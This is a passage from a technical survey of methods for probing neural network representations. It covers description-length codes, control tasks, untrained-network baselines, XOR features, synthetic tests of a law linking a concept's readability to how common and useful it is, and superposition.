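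Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment using a nonlinear probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, accuracy was 93.7% for the real labels and 96.3% for the control labels. Selectivity was therefore negative, but the code for the real labels was shorter, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the control labels. On the next layer, the codes were 96 kilobits for the real labels and 515 for the control labels. Of the ten probe sizes tested, eight were more accurate on the control labels at the lowest layer, but the real labels had the shorter code with all ten.

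They also tried a variational code, which counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights and removes units that save fewer bits than they add. On the second-lowest layer, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real labels, and to 272 and 260 for the control labels.

A code length still depends on the size of the dataset, an objection that Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) raise in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. Suppose that after the first 1,000 labels P still needs 0.2 bits per label, while Q's rate falls to 0.1. Q's code is 270 bits longer at that point, so it takes another 2,700 labels to match P's. P therefore has the shorter code up to 3,700 labels, and Q has the shorter code after that. They propose setting a target loss instead and, for example, counting how many examples a probe needs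 to reach it.

Researchers still use the online code. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) applies it to features of speech sounds. To compare languages and datasets of different sizes, it divides the code length without a probe by the code length with one. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combines the online code with control tasks, on the principle that a selective probe should fail to compress the control labels.

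The compression score needs a correction before it can rank concepts. If a concept occurs in 1% of inputs, a code that always predicts "no" with 99% confidence uses only 0.08 bits per label. It compresses the labels by a factor of 12 without using the representation. The fair baseline is therefore a code based on the concept's frequency.

### Accuracy against complexity

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues train many probes on each representation and plot accuracy against complexity, instead of choosing a single capacity. The Pareto frontier is the set of probes for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. One representation is clearly better than another for a task if its frontier is higher at every level of complexity. If the frontiers cross, which representation is better depends on the probe's complexity.

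For linear probes, they measure complexity by the rank of the weight matrix or by its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. For nonlinear probes, they shuffle the labels of individual examples, train the probe on them, and record its accuracy on the training set. Training accuracy is the right measure because held-out accuracy on shuffled labels would be at chance for every probe.

When simplicity is the only goal, the best-scoring representation can be one that contains no grammar. Pimentel and colleagues found that very simple probes did best with a one-hot code, a list with a separate entry for each word. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, this code and another without context gave better part-of-speech accuracy than the transformer BERT at every nuclear norm. They concluded that the task was too easy. On full grammatical parsing, which requires context, BERT was clearly ahead in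 English.

The nuclear norm also distorts comparisons between concepts, because a probe needs large weights to read a concept stored in a low-variance direction, which makes that concept look complex. Ridge regression underrates such concepts for the same reason. Whitening the representation first removes the differences in variance.

Li and Subramani compare only two points on the curve, which takes less computation. They subtract the linear probe's selectivity from the nonlinear probe's and interpret a negative gap as a sign that the extra capacity picked up spurious correlations.

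### The debate over control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a probe should be simple. They treat probing as estimating the mutual information between a representation and a concept, which is how many bits one reveals about the other. A probe's cross-entropy gives a lower bound on this quantity, and a better probe gives a tighter bound, so limiting the probe only makes the estimate worse. They therefore see no difference between extracting a concept and learning the task.

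They also find control tasks unnatural. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has the same label everywhere, so the ideal solver is a lookup table. Maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is a large part of knowing a language.

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that, on their view, if a network gives every sentence a different representation, it loses no information, so a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about the network. They suggest studying how easy a concept is to extract, but leave defining ease of extraction to future work.

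Linear readability is one such definition, and it justifies restricting the probe to a weighted sum. Within that restriction, their argument for using the best available probe still holds. *Conditional probing* (2021) makes this precise by fixing a family of probes and measuring how much adding a representation to a baseline lowers their cross-entropy. For the earlier example, "exactly one of A and B occurs", we can use the pair (A, B) as the baseline and make all four inputs equally likely. Adding the product AB then lowers a linear probe's cross-entropy from 1 bit per label to almost zero, while the mutual information with the label stays the same.

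Another reply is that the two camps disagree less than they seem to. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that selectivity and the information-based criterion have very similar errors if both use cross-entropy. Its experiments support this only weakly, since the correlations between the two criteria across probes were between 0.09 and 0.16. But the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion correlated just as weakly, so the choice of score mattered about as much as the choice of criterion.

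Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a more serious difficulty. Two checks ranked their probing methods differently by how much each method learns by itself. Instead of a separate classifier, they trained a prefix of artificial tokens that steers the language model GPT-2 to answer the probing question. The prefix had the lowest selectivity, at 19.8 points, compared with 24.4 for a nonlinear probe and 40.8 for a linear one. But on a GPT-2 with random weights, the prefix got only 13.1% of the real labels right, barely more than always guessing the most common one, while the linear probe got 38.8% and the nonlinear probe 47.9%.

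They also ran the control task on the random network. Accuracy fell from 48.8% to 35.8% for the linear probe, from 69.6% to 45.7% for the nonlinear probe and from 74.5% to 7.7% for the prefix. Control accuracy therefore depends on the network as well as the probe.

Control tasks allow a fair comparison between two probes on the same layer, but not between layers. A probe has to identify a word from its representation before it can give the memorised label, so the control score depends on the representation as well as on the probe's ability to memorise. In Hewitt and Liang's results, the linear probe's selectivity rose from 26.0 on ELMo's first contextual layer to 31.4 on its second, but its accuracy on the real labels fell from 97.2% to 96.6%. The whole increase in selectivity came from a 6-point drop in accuracy on the control labels.

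### Using the same probes for every concept

A test of a theory should whiten the representations, then use the same probe family, penalty and number of training examples for every concept in the ranking. Unequal sample sizes can change the order. When Wang and colleagues cut the training data for part-of-speech probes to 1/64, median accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.72. Random sampling also gives few examples of rare concepts. A concept that occurs in 1% of inputs will appear in only about 10 of 1,000. Sampling 500 inputs with each concept and 500 without it, and scoring by AUC, makes results for rare and common concepts more comparable.

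The researcher should then repeat the ranking at several capacities, for example with 500, 5,000 and 50,000 examples and a range of penalties, and report how many pairs of concepts are in the predicted order each time. Five concepts form ten pairs, and a random ranking orders five of them correctly on average. If the theory orders nine correctly at every capacity, the choice of probe is unlikely to explain the result. If it orders nine correctly with 500 examples but only five with 50,000, it has predicted how quickly a probe learns each concept rather than how well the best linear probe can read it.

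These precautions matter least in a narrow bottleneck. A linear probe on two dimensions has only three adjustable numbers, so it cannot memorise 1,000 arbitrary labels. A probe on a pretrained language model often can memorise that many, because the model's activations have thousands of dimensions.

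## Checking that training, not a rich representation, made the concept readable

A linear probe that can't memorise its labels may still read a concept that the network never learned. An untrained network computes thousands of functions of its input, and some weighted sum of them may happen to match the concept. The probe then does far better on the real labels than on control labels, although training contributed nothing. Testing a theory that derives readability from the training loss therefore requires comparing trained networks with untrained ones.

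### Why random networks make concepts readable

No weighted sum of A and B can compute the earlier example, "exactly one of A and B occurs". But if a ReLU unit receives a random mixture of A and B, its output usually bends somewhere between the four possible inputs, and a weighted sum of a few such outputs can separate the cases where exactly one occurs from the others.

The general result concerns networks with many random units. Suppose that a concept y is a weighted average over all the units the network could have drawn, where unit i has output fᵢ(x) and weight βᵢ. A network with d units contains a random sample of them. A probe that gives each unit the weight βᵢ/d computes the sample average, which approaches y as d grows. Its expected squared error is at most

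K²R² / d,

where K is the largest output a unit can have and R² is the average of β². Kutluozen and colleagues derive from this that K²R²/(εδ) units are enough to keep the error below ε with probability 1 − δ. If K²R² is 2, for example, 400 units give an error below 0.05 with 90% probability.

R is small for concepts that vary smoothly with the input and can be very large for erratic ones, such as whether the input contains an odd number of twenty given words. So random networks of realistic width don't make every concept readable. The result also shows only that good probe weights exist, and a probe trained on few examples may not find them.

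### Three diagnostics

Kutluozen and colleagues ran a simulation to see how wide a network has to be. They drew pairs of numbers from a square, passed each pair through 256 fixed random cosine functions and fed the results to a ReLU network. They compared a version of the network that kept its random weights with one trained to output the original pair. At a width of about 100, probes on the random network already had an R² near 1, as high as on the trained one.

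The two representations still had very different shapes. In a trained network with a penalty on large weights, the points lay close to a plane, and two directions accounted for 99.6% of their variance. In the random network, the points lay on a curved surface, and their variance was spread over hundreds of directions. Kutluozen and colleagues propose three diagnostics to detect such differences.

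Reverse predictivity uses the concepts to predict the representation:

R²_rev = 1 − average ‖h − (Vy + m)‖² / average ‖h − h̄‖².

Here y is the list of concept values, V and m are the best weights and constants, and h̄ is the average representation. Suppose two activations hold one concept each and 98 others hold unrelated numbers of the same variance. An ordinary probe reads both concepts perfectly, but R²_rev is only 0.02.

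Reverse predictivity has a ceiling, because a linear function of r independent concepts can vary in at most r directions. It can't explain more variance than the r largest principal components, the directions in which the representation varies most. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of these components, from largest to smallest, the ceiling is

C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d).

With variances of 5, 3, 1 and 1, two concepts can explain at most 80% of the total variance (8 out of 10). Dividing R²_rev by this maximum, C_r, gives the share of the attainable variance that the concepts explain.

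Spectral concentration measures whether the concepts account for the leading components. The researcher predicts each of the first r components from the concepts and averages the results:

SC = (1/r) × [R² for component 1 + … + R² for component r].

The third diagnostic is transfer, in which a researcher trains a probe under one condition and tests it under another.

Reverse predictivity was the only measure that clearly separated trained from random networks at every width in the simulation, and it was about 0.2 for the random network at width 1,024. Spectral concentration in random networks rose from 0.16 at width 4 to 0.71 at width 1,024, and wide random networks also caught up with trained ones on transfer to pairs outside the training region.

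Low reverse predictivity isn't evidence against the commonness-times-usefulness law, because the loss doesn't determine the variance of each direction. In the simulation, removing the penalty on large weights lowered R²_rev from 0.99 to 0.78, while the ordinary R² stayed at 1.000.

### Trained and untrained vision models

Kutluozen and colleagues then applied the diagnostics to DINOv3, using drawings of four people and two animals in two visual styles. The concepts were their 12 position coordinates. With a cross-validated penalty, which gives the fairer comparison, the average R² was 0.91 for the trained model and 0.66 for an untrained copy. The relative difference was larger for reverse predictivity. In one style, the positions accounted for 0.35 of the attainable share in the trained model and 0.05 in the untrained one.

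A linear probe on the raw pixels, with images shrunk to 32 by 32, did even better, with an R² of 0.995. Averaged over both styles, positions accounted for 0.42 of the attainable share in the pixels, 0.31 in the trained model and 0.04 in the untrained copy. Training made positions more prominent than random weights did, but a linear probe could also read them directly from the pixels.

On 3D Shapes, a set of images of one object against a plain background, the untrained copy of DINOv3 scored higher than the trained one. Both had an R² of 0.96, but the concepts accounted for 0.72 of the attainable share in the untrained copy and only 0.15 in the trained one. In images this simple, a few properties such as colour and size explain most of the pixel variation, so a random network that stays close to its input scores well. High scores on the diagnostics therefore aren't enough to show that a network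 has learned anything.

All these results come from vision models. Kutluozen and colleagues expect the diagnostics to apply unchanged to language models once the researcher specifies the concepts. But a language model probably represents thousands of concepts, so a dozen of them would account for only a small share of the variance even if each had its own direction. Comparing that share with the share in an untrained copy will therefore be more informative than the share alone.

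### Untrained baselines for language models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 demonstration in which uncorrected statistics seemed to show that a dead salmon's brain responded to photographs of people. It proposes comparing the trained network with B random ones and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

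With only one random network to compare against, the p-value can't fall below 0.5, however large the difference. The minimum is 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100. Random networks need no training, so there is little reason to use only one.

The test weakens some familiar results. In the language model BERT, probes for whether a film review is positive beat guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, because much of it is readable from the individual tokens and survives random layers.

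The choice of what to randomise also matters. For the language model Pythia-160m, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* keeps the trained token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) and randomises everything after them. A linear probe on the embeddings alone predicts the latitude and longitude of place names with an R² of about 0.45. R² falls to about 0.38 after the random layers but is clearly higher after the trained ones. Comparing the two isolates what the layers learned, whereas randomising the embeddings too would measure the effect of all the training.

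In other models, the effect of training varies. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) detects concepts directly in the activations of three language models, without fitting a probe. It reports AUCs of 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 for random ones, and attributes the random models' success to similarities between input embeddings. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), training made almost no difference. For every property tested on 32,054 molecules, linear probes on the trained and untrained networks scored within 0.036 of each other. Only the trained network could design good molecules, so it had learned something that these probes couldn't detect.

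### High selectivity without much learning

In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) tested eight language models on technical drawings written out as text. One probe predicted how two elements of a drawing relate, for example whether two lines are parallel. Another predicted whether the whole drawing has too few constraints, too many or exactly enough. They scored both probes by macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives every class equal weight.

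| Representation | Relation between two elements | Status of the whole drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Raw numbers, linear classifier | 0.372 | 0.384 |
| Raw numbers, boosted decision trees | 0.697 | 0.695 |
| Untrained language models | 0.475–0.546 | 0.676–0.690 |
| Trained language models | 0.678–0.720 | 0.718–0.739 |

Selectivity for relations was between 0.558 and 0.597 in the trained models, so the probes were not just fitting arbitrary labels. But the control score was close to chance. If it is also close to chance in the untrained models, their selectivity would be about 0.35 to 0.42, which would mean high selectivity is possible without training the network.

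For the status of the whole drawing, a linear classifier on the raw numbers barely beats chance, but a linear probe on an untrained transformer scores within about 0.05 of a probe on the trained one. The random layers evidently supply most of the nonlinear combinations the probe needs, as expected from the random-features argument. Boosted trees, which build their own nonlinear combinations, do about as well from the raw numbers.

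Readability also did not predict behaviour. When Liang and colleagues asked the models to name the relation, macro-F1 was between 0.028 and 0.344, compared with 0.683 to 0.725 for probes on the same pairs. One model, Mistral-7B, gave the same answer 99.8% of the time. Correcting for each model's preferred answers raised the range only to 0.142–0.380.

Liang and colleagues also tried steering three of the models from "no constraint" towards "parallel". At the highest strength, this produced the intended answer in at most 7% of cases, no better than steering in random directions. Fine-tuning on 400 labelled pairs raised the same three models' scores from at most 0.141 to at least 0.637. The models may have learned to output information they already represented, but fine-tuning may also have changed the representations. The study used only one untrained copy per model, so its confidence intervals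 don't include variation between random copies.

### XORs of arbitrary features

Linear probes can also read seemingly useless combinations of features from trained language models. In a set of statements such as "Alice: The city of Lyon is not in Peru", half begin with "Alice", half begin with "Bob", and half contain "not". A linear probe on LLaMA-2-13B can tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of "begins with Alice" and "contains not" is true, which is the XOR of two features with no obvious connection. But in another model, probes for a similar XOR reached only 75% accuracy. If all four combinations are equally common, a probe gets that score by answering "at least one is true".

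Shuffling LLaMA-2-13B's weights tests whether any large network makes XORs readable by chance. The two simple features stay readable in the shuffled model, but the probe for their XOR no longer exceeds 75% accuracy. Chance may still contribute in other networks, since small random ReLU networks make XORs readable when their input contains many copies of each feature.

Another explanation is interference. If the model represents A slightly differently when B is present, perhaps because the same attention heads handle both, the representation contains a small term proportional to AB. This makes A + B − 2AB readable even though nothing in the model depends on it.

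Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, explains XORs as a by-product of other logical operations. In this experiment, a small network had to report, for every pair among 100 yes-or-no inputs, whether both were on, with only three inputs on at a time. Each neuron ended up giving every input one of two weights, for example 0.1 or −0.25. For any two inputs A and B, this divides the neurons into four groups. Group 1 gives both inputs the positive weight, group 2 gives it only to A, group 3 only to B, and group 4 to neither. With a constant of 0.05 and the other inputs off, their outputs after ReLU are:

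| A, B | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network learned to compute 4(G₁ − G₂ − G₃ + G₄), where G₁ to G₄ are these outputs. This sum equals 1 only when both inputs are on. A probe can also read the XOR from the same neurons, because (20/3)(G₂ + G₃ − 2G₄) equals 1 when exactly one input is on. Newgas found a similar pattern when the first layer kept its random weights, so the pattern doesn't depend on these particular weights.

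The XORs may also be more useful than they look. The word "not" reverses the meaning of a statement, so combining it with other features could help a model predict the next token. The XOR of "contains *true*" and "contains *banana*" seems less likely to help, but a probe on LLaMA-2-13B could also read it.

No model can make every such combination readable. With n independent yes-or-no features, there are about 2ⁿ XORs of two or more features. A theorem by Jürgen Forster implies that reading all of them without error takes roughly 2^(n/2) dimensions. A representation with 4,096 dimensions could therefore do this for at most about 24 features.

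### XORs as negative controls

Arbitrary XORs are good negative controls because they can be as common as possible without being useful. For example, the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains not" is true of half the statements, so it has the highest possible variance. Ranking concepts by commonness alone puts it at the top, while the commonness-times-usefulness law puts it at the bottom if it doesn't help predict the next token.

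A researcher could choose ten unrelated features, form the XORs of all 45 pairs, and estimate how useful each XOR is before fitting any probes. If the theory's top-ranked interactions are no more readable than these XORs, the ranking has failed. AUC is a better score than accuracy here because, when the four combinations of A and B are equally common, any weighted sum of A and B has an AUC of exactly 0.5 for their XOR but can reach 75% accuracy.

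In LLaMA-2-13B, a probe reads an apparently useless XOR almost perfectly, which seems to conflict with the law. The law can still hold, because a representation with 5,120 dimensions is not a narrow bottleneck and the model doesn't have to discard anything. But then the law predicts little about such layers. The XOR is at least less prominent than the two simple features it combines. Those features show up in the first and third principal components, but the XOR shows up only from about the sixth.

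XORs also make transfer harder. Suppose a representation encodes A and the XOR of A and B equally strongly, which is the case of zero concept alignment in Yang and colleagues' theory. A probe for A trained only where B is false then does no better than guessing where B is true. Real probes usually transfer better, and Newgas suggests that a penalty on large weights explains why. In the small network, the XOR needs weights more than twice as large as those for A alone, so the penalty favours A.

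### A checklist

Before crediting training with a concept's readability, a researcher should run four checks:

| Check | What to run | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | The same type of probe, with its own cross-validated penalty, on at least 20 random copies of the network | Some random copies score as high as the trained network |
| Raw-input baseline | A linear and a nonlinear classifier on the tokens or their embeddings | The linear classifier matches the probe |
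| Arbitrary combinations | Probes for XORs of unrelated features, chosen in advance | The XORs are as readable as the theory's top interactions |
| Transfer | A probe trained in one context and tested in another, on trained and untrained networks | The trained network transfers no better than the untrained ones |

A nonlinear classifier that succeeds on the raw input shows that the input contains the information. This is not a warning sign in itself, because the network may still have made that information linearly readable. The untrained networks need their own transfer scores because probes on some of them transfer well. In Kutluozen and colleagues' test across visual styles, the predictions of probes on the image model CLIP correlated with the true positions at 0.34 when CLIP was trained and 0.31 when it was not.

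### Scoring the gain from training

A concept's gain is its score in the trained network minus its average score in the untrained copies. Ranking concepts by gain instead of score can reverse their order. In the language model Qwen2.5-3B, Liang and colleagues' probes score 0.739 for the status of the whole drawing and 0.694 for relations between elements, but the gains are 0.05 and 0.22. In another of Kutluozen and colleagues' tests, the position and size of a cartoon face are about as readable from an untrained DINOv3 as from the trained model. The shape of the eyes and mouth is mostly unreadable from the untrained model, while the trained model gives an R² of 0.67 to 0.99.

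The law predicts that training can make most interactions less readable. Suppose an untrained network computes 40 uncorrelated interactions of equal variance, then passes them through a random linear bottleneck with 10 dimensions. Each interaction has an expected R² of 10/40, or 0.25. After training, the law predicts an R² of 1 for ten of them and 0 for the other thirty, so the gains are +0.75 and −0.25. A theory that explains readability by a rich representation alone provides no basis for predicting these losses or which interactions they will affect.

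Gain has its own weakness, because a concept that scores 0.95 in an untrained network can gain at most 0.05. Dividing a positive gain by the largest possible gain helps, but the result becomes unstable as that maximum shrinks. A gain of zero also doesn't mean that training had no effect, since the network may have had to preserve the concept while discarding others. A test of the theory should therefore compare its ranking with both the raw scores and the gains. If the ranking matches only the raw scores, the theory may have identified concepts that are easy to read from any network.

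## Testing the prediction on synthetic data

In natural text, an interaction's frequency and usefulness tend to be correlated with its other properties. For example, networks seem to learn simple patterns first, but *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks change during training, points out that simple patterns may also be the most frequent ones in natural data. Networks could therefore be learning them first because they are frequent. Synthetic data can separate these explanations because researchers can set an interaction's frequency, usefulness and difficulty independently.

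### A grid of 16 interactions

A suitable design has one yes-or-no interaction for each combination of four levels of commonness and four levels of usefulness. Each interaction has its own two input bits, A and B. A is a fair coin toss, and B equals A except with probability q. The interaction is present when A and B differ, which happens in a fraction q of inputs. This is an XOR, so a linear probe can't read it from the raw bits.

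The network predicts one of 32 tokens, which are equally likely when no interaction occurs. Each interaction raises the scores of half the tokens by s and lowers the rest by s, so its usefulness is s². The researcher chooses the halves so that any two interactions push exactly half of the tokens in the same direction, which makes their effects unrelated. With s between 0.10 and 0.28, the products of variance and usefulness, in units of 0.0002, are:

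| Variance (how often it occurs) | Usefulness 0.01 | Usefulness 0.02 | Usefulness 0.04 | Usefulness 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (2.0% of inputs) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.04 (4.2%) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.08 (8.8%) | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| 0.16 (20%) | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |

The researcher first tests the network from the derivation, which takes the 16 precomputed interactions as input. The researcher trains 20 copies with different random seeds for each bottleneck width d from 1 to 16.

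With d = 6, the lowest possible excess loss is 0.0049, and a network that kept the most common interactions instead would reach 0.0057 at best. Noise from randomly sampled tokens could hide such a small difference, so it is better to train on the exact token probabilities, which the researcher knows. The network should also get new inputs at every step. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026) find in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that networks move from simple features to complex ones as the training set grows, so the size of a fixed dataset would also affect which features the network learns.

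The researcher then uses a linear probe to measure each interaction's R² on held-out inputs, and also reports AUC because R² can favour common interactions. They average each interaction's scores over all the widths, rank the interactions by these averages, and compare that ranking with the ranking by product. They measure the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

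A high correlation would be weaker evidence for the commonness-times-usefulness law than it seems. On this grid, ranking by the product has a rank correlation of 0.70 with ranking by commonness alone, and the same with ranking by usefulness alone. So the law would still score 0.70 even if usefulness had no effect on readability. The researcher therefore has to report how well each of the three rankings correlates with readability.

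### Three sharp predictions

The law also makes predictions that a rank correlation would not test. The cutoff should move with the width of the bottleneck. At d = 6, the six interactions with products of 16 or more should have an R² near 1, and the other ten should have an R² near 0. The most important cases are two corners of the grid, both of which the law predicts the network will drop. Ranking by commonness would keep the interaction with variance 0.16 and usefulness 0.01, and ranking by usefulness would keep the one with variance 0.02 and usefulness 0.08.

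Second, interactions with equal products should be equally readable. Four interactions have a product of 8, although the most common has eight times the variance of the rarest. All four should be unreadable at d = 6 and readable at d = 10. Widths of 7 to 9 are a poor test because the tie is not quite exact. Missing the rarest of the four alone adds 0.00077 to the loss, and missing the most common alone adds 0.00080, so a well-trained network might keep the more common ones first.

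Third, rotating the dictionary should leave the original interactions as readable as before, because the theory predicts the same subspace. To test this, the researcher whitens the 16 interactions, replaces them in the network's input with 16 random mixtures at right angles to one another, and trains again. The rotation doesn't change the lowest possible loss, but it can change the result of training. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so it can follow a different path when the inputs are rotated. If readability changes, the choice of dictionary matters in a way that the loss alone cannot explain.

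### Easy features can displace useful ones

All 16 interactions are equally hard to compute. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020), an early controlled study, shows why this matters. Hermann and Lampinen built two sets of images. In one, each image shows a large letter made of many small copies of a different letter. The other shows ten shapes in every combination of ten textures and ten colours. They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify one feature, then fitted linear probes for all the features.

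Training made the target feature more readable than in an untrained network, unless it was already perfectly readable there. The irrelevant features became less readable but stayed above chance. Both changes were in the direction the law predicts. There was no clean cutoff, but the law predicts one only when room is limited.

They then made two features predict the label equally well. When shape and colour both predicted it perfectly, colour was almost perfectly readable from AlexNet, but shape was much less readable, and in some layers less readable than before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, shape was more readable than texture. ResNet-50 favoured the same feature in each pair, and in both networks the results matched the order of readability before training, which was colour, shape, then texture. Two pairs are a small test, since random guesses would get both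 right a quarter of the time.

The commonness-times-usefulness law could not have predicted which feature the network would prefer, because two features that always agree in the training data have identical variances and covariances. The preference must come from something else, and readability at initialisation is a plausible candidate.

A third dataset tested whether a network would prefer an easy feature to a more useful one. Each input was a list of 32 bits. The first 16 held an easy feature that a weighted sum could recover, and the other 16 held a hard feature that required an XOR. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. The network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature matched the label only 80% of the time. If the two labels are equally common, the hard feature alone gives 0.53 bits of information about the label and the easy one 0.28, so the network preferred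 a feature with about half as much information. Nonlinear probes recovered little more of the hard feature than linear probes did. But the network had only 256 training examples, and the result of Kasetty and colleagues suggests that more data might have helped the hard feature.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues distinguished how well a feature predicts the label from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. In their main experiments, they made a feature more available by multiplying its part of the input by a constant. One feature predicted the label 90% of the time, while the other did so 85% of the time but had 64 times the scale. Networks with ReLU layers relied on the larger feature more than the best possible classifier would, and this bias grew with depth. Linear networks showed little bias.

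This is a problem for the law, which predicts that a feature's scale shouldn't matter. The linear networks roughly follow the law, but networks with even a single hidden layer of ReLU units don't. Hermann and colleagues measured which feature determined the network's answers, so someone would have to repeat the experiment with probes to see whether scale affects readability in the same way.

### Complexity and learning order

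In these experiments, features competed to predict a single label. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) removed the competition by giving each feature its own output. A small network received 32 bits and was trained to output two features. The easy one was the value of a single bit, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other bits were on. The network learned both perfectly. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature still accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard one for only about 5%.

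Both features must be linearly readable in that layer, because the network's outputs are weighted sums of the layer's activations. The experiment therefore shows a bias in how much variance each feature accounts for, not in how readable it is. But a probe with a large penalty on its weights would turn that difference in variance into a difference in measured readability.

The 2024 study found two causes of the gap. The first is that networks learn easy features earlier, and features learned earlier take up more variance. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The second is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For the XOR of A and B, it might represent "A but not B" and "B but not A" separately, and much of that variance doesn't count towards the XOR. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance from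 every pattern of the relevant bits, the gap disappeared.

Features present in 10% of the data also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. We would expect this from the law, but it is weak support because the networks learned all the features and didn't have to drop any.

The researchers created an artificial bottleneck by keeping only the two largest principal components of the representation. The network's output was still perfect for the easy feature but no better than chance for the hard one, which needed at least four components. This network was trained without a bottleneck, and one trained with it could adapt.

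The bias has exceptions. With moderate dropout, networks trained with Adam slightly favoured the hard feature by the end of training. ResNets trained on pictures of single objects gave more variance to shape than to colour, although they learned colour faster. The 16-interaction test should therefore use more than one training algorithm and record when the network learns each interaction. If learning order predicts readability better than the products do, the law may describe a by-product of training.

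### Toy models of superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* made an earlier prediction about which features survive a bottleneck. Its synthetic features are zero with probability S, called their sparsity, and otherwise take a random value between 0 and 1. A network compresses n features x into m numbers and tries to reconstruct them as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The loss is the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance that the researcher sets. In this model, importance represents a feature's usefulness, and sparsity determines how common the feature is.

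Without the ReLU, the network keeps the m most important features (if all are equally sparse) and ignores the rest. This is the same cutoff as in the commonness-times-usefulness law. With the ReLU, the result is the same when features are dense, but when they are sparse, the network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. In one example, the network has five features and two dimensions. At 80% sparsity, it stores four of the features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five as a pentagon. Features in superposition interfere with one another, but they rarely occur together, and the ReLU removes much of the interference.

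Linear probes have no ReLU to do this, so five uncorrelated features that share two dimensions equally can each reach an R² of at most 0.4. Whether superposition refutes the law's cutoff again depends on which score is used.

If the toy model has room for only one of two correlated features, it stores their sum and discards their difference, as the theory predicts for M and N. But if the features are sparse enough, it stores both side by side. *Toy Models of Superposition* says it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

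Later work found that the data alone don't determine whether there is a cutoff. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained a similar model with 1,000 features of unequal frequency and between 10 and 100 dimensions. They varied weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step. With strong weight decay, the network kept roughly as many features as it had dimensions, mostly the frequent ones. With weak or negative weight decay, it represented almost all of them, with overlaps. The output layers of the four language model families they examined looked like the second case. They suggest that cross-entropy may encourage the overlaps, which would be a problem for a theory that derives a cutoff from cross-entropy.

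Words in real text are also correlated, so a model can use one word as evidence for another, as with "December" and "Christmas". In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the toy model to compress lists of which of 10,000 words occur in a passage. In a model with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words with an R² of at least 0.5. Another 4,073 words reached that level only with a nonlinear decoder. Every word counts equally in this loss, so the law would also predict an advantage for frequent words, but it doesn't predict that thousands of others can be recovered nonlinearly. Prieto and colleagues also found that narrow bottlenecks and weight decay push the model towards linear solutions.

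*Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the toy model's features split into groups that interfere only within the group. But which features overlap can depend largely on chance. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), researchers trained ten networks with 30 class features in 10 dimensions and compared the angles between the features. The average correlation between two networks' patterns of angles was 0.17 with uncorrelated inputs and 0.88 with correlations across all the inputs. A test on uncorrelated interactions therefore needs many seeds, and it should compare readability scores instead of individual directions.

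### Breaking one assumption at a time

The basic 16-interaction network simulates the theory's own model, so if it passes every test, this mainly shows that the algebra is right and that training finds the minimum. Jiang and colleagues drew their data from the model their theorems assume, so their simulations have the same weakness. *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* reports that its predicted directions were the most readable on synthetic data, but how strongly this supports the theory depends on whether the theory could have failed in that simulation.

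The more informative runs change one assumption and leave everything else as it was:

| Assumption | Change | Sign that the prediction depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| The dictionary is fixed | Supply raw bits and a hidden ReLU layer, and make half the interactions depend on four bits instead of two | Two-bit interactions are more readable than four-bit ones with the same product |
| Score changes are small | Multiply them all by ten | Common interactions are more readable than rare ones with the same product, or many more than d have a high AUC |
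| F is constant | Make one token almost certain in half the inputs, and let some interactions occur only there | Those interactions are less readable than their average usefulness predicts |
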